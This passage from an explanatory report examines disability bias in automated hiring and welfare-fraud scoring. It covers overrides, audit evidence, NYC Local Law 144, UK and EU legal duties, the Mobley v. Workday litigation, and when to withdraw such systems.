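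Sellers cites a survey by the careers company MyPerfectResume in which half of employers said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before anyone reviews them. Even careful reviewers cannot help applicants whose applications never reach them.

### Manual overrides for unusual cases

In 2019, Trewin and colleagues discussed manual overrides as a way to handle outliers, meaning people whose data differ from most of the examples a model learned from. An override lets a person set aside the model's result. It is difficult to find the people who need an override without making them all ask for one.

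The video software could send a recording to a recruiter whenever its average confidence in the transcript falls below 70%. Suppose it sends 60 of the 1,000 recordings, including the five from suitable applicants with severe speech impairments. The other 55 are from applicants who have impairments or unfamiliar accents, or who recorded in noisy rooms. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 15 hours, and nobody would have to disclose a disability to get one.

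The rule misses errors the software makes with high confidence. It also misses applicants whose recordings look ordinary, such as someone who gives short answers to avoid stammering. An employer therefore still needs to let people request a review themselves.

Overrides can become a source of unfairness if recruiters use them for applicants they like. The employer should require a written reason for each override and compare how often different groups receive them. The vendor can also use these reasons to find faults in the model. If 12 of 20 overrides result from the same faulty measurement, correcting it will help people whose cases nobody reviewed.

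### The work of asking

When adjustments depend on requests, disabled people have to find out what the software measures, predict how it will misread them, choose a change that would help and ask for it in time. Under British law, an applicant who explains too little may lose the right to an adjustment, but explaining more means revealing private information to a stranger who may hold it against them.

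People can have good reasons to keep quiet. Mallon said he did not phone AECOM because an experience with another employer had left him afraid of being laughed at. D.K. did ask, and had warned the company a year earlier, but by her account she still did the interview without proper captions. In a piece for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she described the advice about active listening as "deeply offensive" to her as a Deaf woman.

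An employer can reduce this burden by offering the most useful changes to everyone. Captions and a choice between spoken and typed answers cost little once the vendor has built them, and an applicant who selects one reveals nothing about their health. Human interviews cost more because they take recruiters' time. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants chose a half-hour interview, recruiters would need 50 hours. An employer that can't spare the time could reserve interviews for people who say that neither recorded nor typed answers would work for them, without asking for medical evidence.

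## Judging whether the testing and correction are enough

People who have to accept, buy, audit or challenge a system usually see a report rather than the model. The report often includes a sentence such as "we found no statistically significant difference for disabled applicants". In the first recruitment round, that sentence would have been true of the 4-point gap between applicants who answered yes to the general disability question and everyone else, because its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12 percentage points. But it would have left out the 20-point gap for applicants with a speech impairment, whose interval runs from roughly 7 to 33, and a reader would not learn of that gap by asking only whether the vendor tested for disability bias.

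### The evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What it should contain | What a gap suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System tested | The version, settings and pass mark that the employer will use | The results may describe a different system |
| Groups and sizes | A row, with counts, for each impairment the system could misread | One "disabled" row may hide a large difference |
| Disclosure | How many people answered, declined or left the question blank, and how each set fared | The results may describe only people who felt safe answering |
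| Results | Selection rates, error rates where possible, and intervals | "No significant difference" may mean "too few people" |
| Labels | Who judged suitability, and by what criteria | The model may simply agree with prejudiced recruiters |
| Changes made | Results before and after each change, on the same test data | The vendor may have found a fault and left it |
| Other groups | Results for every group after each change, including suitable people who now fail | The correction may have moved the harm to someone else |
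| Adjustments | How many people asked, how long they waited, and how many finished and passed | Applicants may not know they can ask |
| Human review | How often reviewers overrule the software, and how they do on planted errors | Reviewers may be approving whatever the software recommends |
| Re-testing | Dates, the events that trigger a new test, and who can switch the system off | The report may describe last year's model |

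Counts are more useful than percentages because a reader can calculate the interval from them. A missing row is not proof of discrimination, since a new vendor may have no figures for real applicants. But even a new vendor can explain what each feature measures and show results from a paid panel, and one that can do neither has not done enough to check its tool for unfairness.

A report of zero adjustment requests needs as much scrutiny as a missing figure. If 1,000 people apply and nobody asks for an adjustment, the most likely explanation is that the invitation to ask was hard to find or that applicants did not trust it.

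The vendor's figures usually cover only the software's scores, so the employer has to work out who passed the whole process. After the correction, the software passes 14 of the 20 suitable applicants with a speech impairment. If four of the other six ask for a human interview and pass it, the group's final pass rate is 18 of 20, though the vendor's report would still show 14. If none of the six knows about the interview, the final rate stays at 14 of 20, and those who fail include all five applicants with severe impairments.

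Buyers have to judge whether the evidence is enough, because no fairness threshold settles it. A buyer can reasonably accept a system if the vendor has fixed the faults it found, people in groups too small to test have a working alternative, and someone has the authority to stop the system when a new test gives bad results. If there is an unexplained gap for a group the system was always likely to assess inaccurately, the buyer has reason to refuse the system, or at least to stop it from rejecting anyone automatically.

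### An accurate bias audit that omits disability

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Under the city's rules, the auditor must calculate either the share of people selected or the share scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio, but does not have to do any of this for disability.

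An audit of the first recruitment round might report these figures:

| Category | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 200 of 500 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 192 of 500 | 38.4% | 0.96 |
| White | 240 of 600 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 58 of 150 | 38.7% | 0.97 |
| Black | 57 of 150 | 38.0% | 0.95 |
| Hispanic | 37 of 100 | 37.0% | 0.93 |

The numbers are all correct, but they would change little if the model rejected everyone who stammers. Eight applicants with a speech impairment passed. If four were men and four were women, and all eight had failed instead, the ratio for women would still be 0.96.

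Adding disability to the list would help less than it seems. The rules let an auditor exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data, although the summary must still give the category's size and rate. The 24 applicants with speech impairments in the larger round made up 0.24% of the total. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

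Research cited in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) found that only 5% of employers had posted an audit. Some of the others may not have had to, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The paper also cites an analysis of 116 published audits, which found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Some audits measured who passed instead of who was filtered out. In the example, 2% of the people who passed have a speech impairment (8 of 392), which is hard to interpret without knowing that 4% of applicants had one.

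Enforcement has also been poor. New York's State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's own agency had found one. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter enforcement would produce more bias audits, but they would still leave out disability, so an employer could not use them to show that its hiring tool is fair to disabled applicants.

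### Who has to test

In Britain, public bodies have the clearest duty. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality, and it covers disability. Binns and Kirkham describe it as an active duty to investigate.

The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. South Wales Police had been scanning people's faces in public places and comparing them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, lost in the High Court in 2019 but won on appeal, partly because the force had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this refusal was understandable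 but said it did not relieve the force of its duty, which the force could not delegate.

The court found a breach because the public body had not checked whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a council that buys the video interview has to see test results or run its own test, rather than rely on the vendor's word that the interview treats people who stammer fairly. But the duty concerns how a public body makes its decision, so a council that finds a gap, weighs it seriously and goes ahead may have complied. A disabled applicant would then need a different claim, such as indirect discrimination.

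Private employers have no equivalent duty. Binns and Kirkham argue that they have an implicit one, because an organisation that doesn't investigate its AI system will almost inevitably break equality law. Investigating is good advice, but an applicant cannot sue an employer merely for failing to test.

Data protection law applies to private organisations too. They must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights, and automated hiring will normally require one. The assessment has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to reduce them. Where appropriate, the organisation should consult the people affected or their representatives, which gives disabled people's organisations a chance to comment before anyone signs a contract. Binns and Kirkham add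 that, under the GDPR's introductory text, organisations should minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects in automated decisions, although this text only guides how courts interpret the binding articles.

An auditor should ask for the assessment and check its date. If the employer wrote it after launch, it did not serve its purpose. If it rates the risk of discrimination as "low" and lists "human review" as the remedy, without naming a disability group or giving any figures, nobody examined the risk. Organisations do not generally have to publish these assessments, but people can request them from public bodies under freedom of information law.

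Article 10 of the EU AI Act will also require providers that train high-risk systems to examine their datasets for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Providers must identify gaps in the data and use datasets that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament approved a delay in June (*AI Act*, 2026), and they now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027.

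The delay may last much longer for some products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by that date fall under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy the video interview in 2028 without Article 10 ever having applied to it. Buyers should ask when the vendor first sold the system, and write the Article 10 checks into the contract if the law doesn't require them.

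### How responsibility splits between vendor and user

The vendor has the model and the employer knows the applicants, but neither can see the whole system. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that the law makes this worse by assuming that employers control hiring from start to finish. They point out that a CV-reading tool may be unbiased when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once its output feeds a particular ranking model and cut-off.

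The video interview could fail in the same way. Suppose a speech recognition company promises an average word error rate below 8% and delivers 6.9%. The rate is 28% for the 4% of applicants who have a speech impairment and 6% for everyone else. The interview vendor tests its scoring model on accurate transcripts and finds no difference between groups. The employer sets the pass mark at 65 without seeing either test. All three can show that they met their own standard, but suitable applicants who stammer still fail. Only a test of the whole system, from recording to decision, would reveal the fault.

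Jurisdictions divide responsibility between vendors and employers differently. Local Law 144 places every obligation on the employer, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit. The AI Act makes the provider responsible for data and design, while the deployer must arrange human oversight, monitor the system and tell applicants about it. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. Under British equality law, the employer remains responsible no matter who built the system.

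An employer can close part of the gap in its contract with the vendor by asking for:

- the transcript and score of every applicant, so that it can compare groups itself
- panel results for each relevant impairment, before it signs and after each update
- notice of updates, with the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one
- permission for an outside auditor or a disabled people's organisation to test the product.

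A small firm may not have the bargaining power to get all four. It can still choose a vendor that already publishes results by impairment, or make any rejections without using the software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case tests whether a vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through hiring platforms that run on Workday's software, without getting any of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging among other things that personality tests on the platform are likely to reveal mental health conditions and screen out people who have them.

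Workday replied that it only supplies software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable as an employer's agent if employers have handed it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. In her hypothetical, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know that it does. Without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the claims that Workday itself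 intended to discriminate, so the case concerns the tools' effects.

The disability claims have fared worse than the legal principle suggests. On 6 March 2026, Lin dismissed the claim of another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because the complaint made "no factual allegations" about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, according to HR Dive (2026). The plaintiffs tried again three weeks later, alleging that the tools pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery.

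On 22 June, Lin let that version proceed, a smaller victory than some headlines implied. The dispute was over whether the new allegations went beyond the changes she had permitted, and she ruled that they did not (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). No one has yet shown that the software uses employment gaps in this way. Workday told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups (Reuters, carried in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

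The June ruling lets applicants outside California rely on the state's anti-discrimination law, and that part of the ruling may matter more to vendors. Workday argued that it could be liable under that law only if its customers were. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an agent is responsible for its own conduct.

Getting evidence has been difficult. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the testing was done to obtain legal advice. The judge held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. She also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant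 data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

A vendor can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people suing it. The ruling gives buyers a strong reason to demand results before they sign a contract. Tests that a vendor runs to satisfy a contract serve a business purpose, so they would probably be harder to withhold in a lawsuit.

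The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants, including disabled applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the challenged features came from two different companies, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the rejections alone cannot show that the features caused them, although comparing rejection rates would give better evidence than individual accounts.

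More than 15,000 people have joined the case, but only for the age claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed as a group action in May 2025. A disability class faces an extra obstacle, because people with depression, people with asthma and people with a history of cancer would have to show that the same software disadvantaged them in similar enough ways. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

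### Welfare scoring in France and Britain

Governments also use scores to choose which benefit claims to check. France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, has used one since 2010 to estimate the risk that it has paid someone the wrong amount. Its benefits reach nearly half the population. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of versions in use until 2018 and published its analysis in November 2023. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a person's score. Receiving the disability allowance for adults while working also raised it.

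Such a feature can be accurate and still do harm. Disabled people with a job have had to declare their income every three months, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. Suppose the agency has overpaid 8% of working disability claimants and 4% of other claimants. Checking the first group finds twice as many errors per check, but 92 of every 100 people in it were paid correctly, and they still face an investigation that may examine their bank accounts. An assessor should therefore ask for the false positive rate in each group, meaning the share of correctly paid people whom the agency investigates. A simpler income form may be the better remedy, because it would prevent the mistakes.

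In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argue that it discriminates and breaches data protection law. The published code comes from older versions, so readers cannot tell from it how the agency scores people today. Anyone relying on the case should check whether the court has ruled and which version the ruling covers.

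Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The department analysed the system's fairness in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. It found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality, the Guardian reported that December. The department had not analysed race, sex or religion.

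The released version hid the details, so a disabled claimant could not tell how large the disparity was or which people it affected. The department said revealing more would help fraudsters. That may justify withholding the features and their weights, but pass rates for broad groups would help them very little. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, had warned in 2023 that the department's ability to test for unfairness was limited, partly because claimants often skip optional questions about themselves.

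The department considered the system reasonable and proportionate to keep, mainly because a member of staff makes the final decision. This safeguard is limited because staff can clear someone whom the software has wrongly flagged but cannot undo the delay, and a person who needs an advance has little money to live on meanwhile. The department did check for unfairness, which South Wales Police had not done in *Bridges*. The equality duty also raises the question of whether the department gave the result enough weight, and an assessor should ask for its latest analysis before answering.

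### The US retreat from disparate impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, the rule against practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close complaints based only on this theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Commission had earlier supported the applicants in the Mobley case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on the four-fifths rule continued the policy of the executive order.

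None of this repeals the Americans with Disabilities Act or its ban on selection criteria that screen out disabled people. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003) that the Act covers disparate impact, and the duty to make accommodations does not depend on disparate impact. The main constitutional objection to disparate-impact liability is also harder to apply to disability. Critics argue that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, which the Constitution allows only in very narrow circumstances. But since *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court has applied a much looser test when governments treat people differently because of disability.

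In practice, applicants lose the Commission's help with investigation. They must still file a complaint with the Commission before suing under the Act, and can go to court even if it does nothing. But the Commission can demand records from an employer, while the Mobley plaintiffs have spent years trying to get records themselves. The withdrawal of guidance may also weaken applicants' cases in court. In her March ruling, Lin was persuaded by the Commission's longstanding view that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, and a judge cannot give the same weight to a document that the agency has withdrawn. State agencies and state laws, such as California's, therefore matter more now, and disabled applicants in states with weak laws depend mainly on private lawyers.

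### When to withdraw a system instead of correcting it

All of this assumes that the system should exist. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What Is the Point of Fairness?*, argue that this assumption is often the wrong place to start. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism. If it were equally accurate for boys and girls, it would be fair in the usual sense, but clinicians would still have the power to decide who counts as autistic and what happens to them afterwards. Bennett and Keyes want designers to ask about justice, including who holds power over disabled people and whether the technology adds to that power.

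For the video interview, this means asking why an employer wants to score fluency before asking how to score it equally. Binns and Kirkham reach a similar point by finding that equality law and data protection law can together leave no lawful way to run a system. They add that some disabled people will avoid a system if they do not trust it with information about their disability. Using a system that deters disabled people in this way may itself be indirect discrimination, even if its scores are accurate, unless the employer can justify using it.

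A welfare model in Amsterdam is a practical example, although it concerned nationality and sex rather than disability. The city built the model to select welfare applications for investigation and found that it wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality. Developers reweighted the training data, and the gap narrowed. But the city dropped the model after a live pilot in which it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, according to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

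The main argument against withdrawing the software is that the prejudice would remain. Somebody would still have to choose among 1,000 applicants, and the field experiments that Wang and colleagues cite suggest that human employers penalise disabled applicants more than language models do. Software is also easier to test with paired CVs, because a recruiter would notice the repetition.

This is a good argument against assuming that people are fairer, but it doesn't support any particular product. The employer can compare the alternatives to find out which is fairer. Suppose its paid panel includes 40 people with speech impairments whom independent experts consider suitable, and the software passes 20 of them. If recruiters working without scores pass 28, the employer should stop using the software to reject people. If the recruiters pass only 14, withdrawing the software would make things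 worse, and the employer should train the recruiters and try again with typed answers or a structured interview. It should make the same comparison for suitable people without a speech impairment, since a method that passes nearly everyone would look fair to both groups but wouldn't help the employer choose between applicants.

The employer can skip the comparison and drop the system if it measures something the job does not need, such as how fluently an accountant speaks. It is also sensible to drop the system when the vendor refuses to show any results by impairment, or when a wrong decision would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. The employer can often keep part of the system, using it to transcribe interviews and schedule appointments while people who have watched the recordings decide whom to hire.
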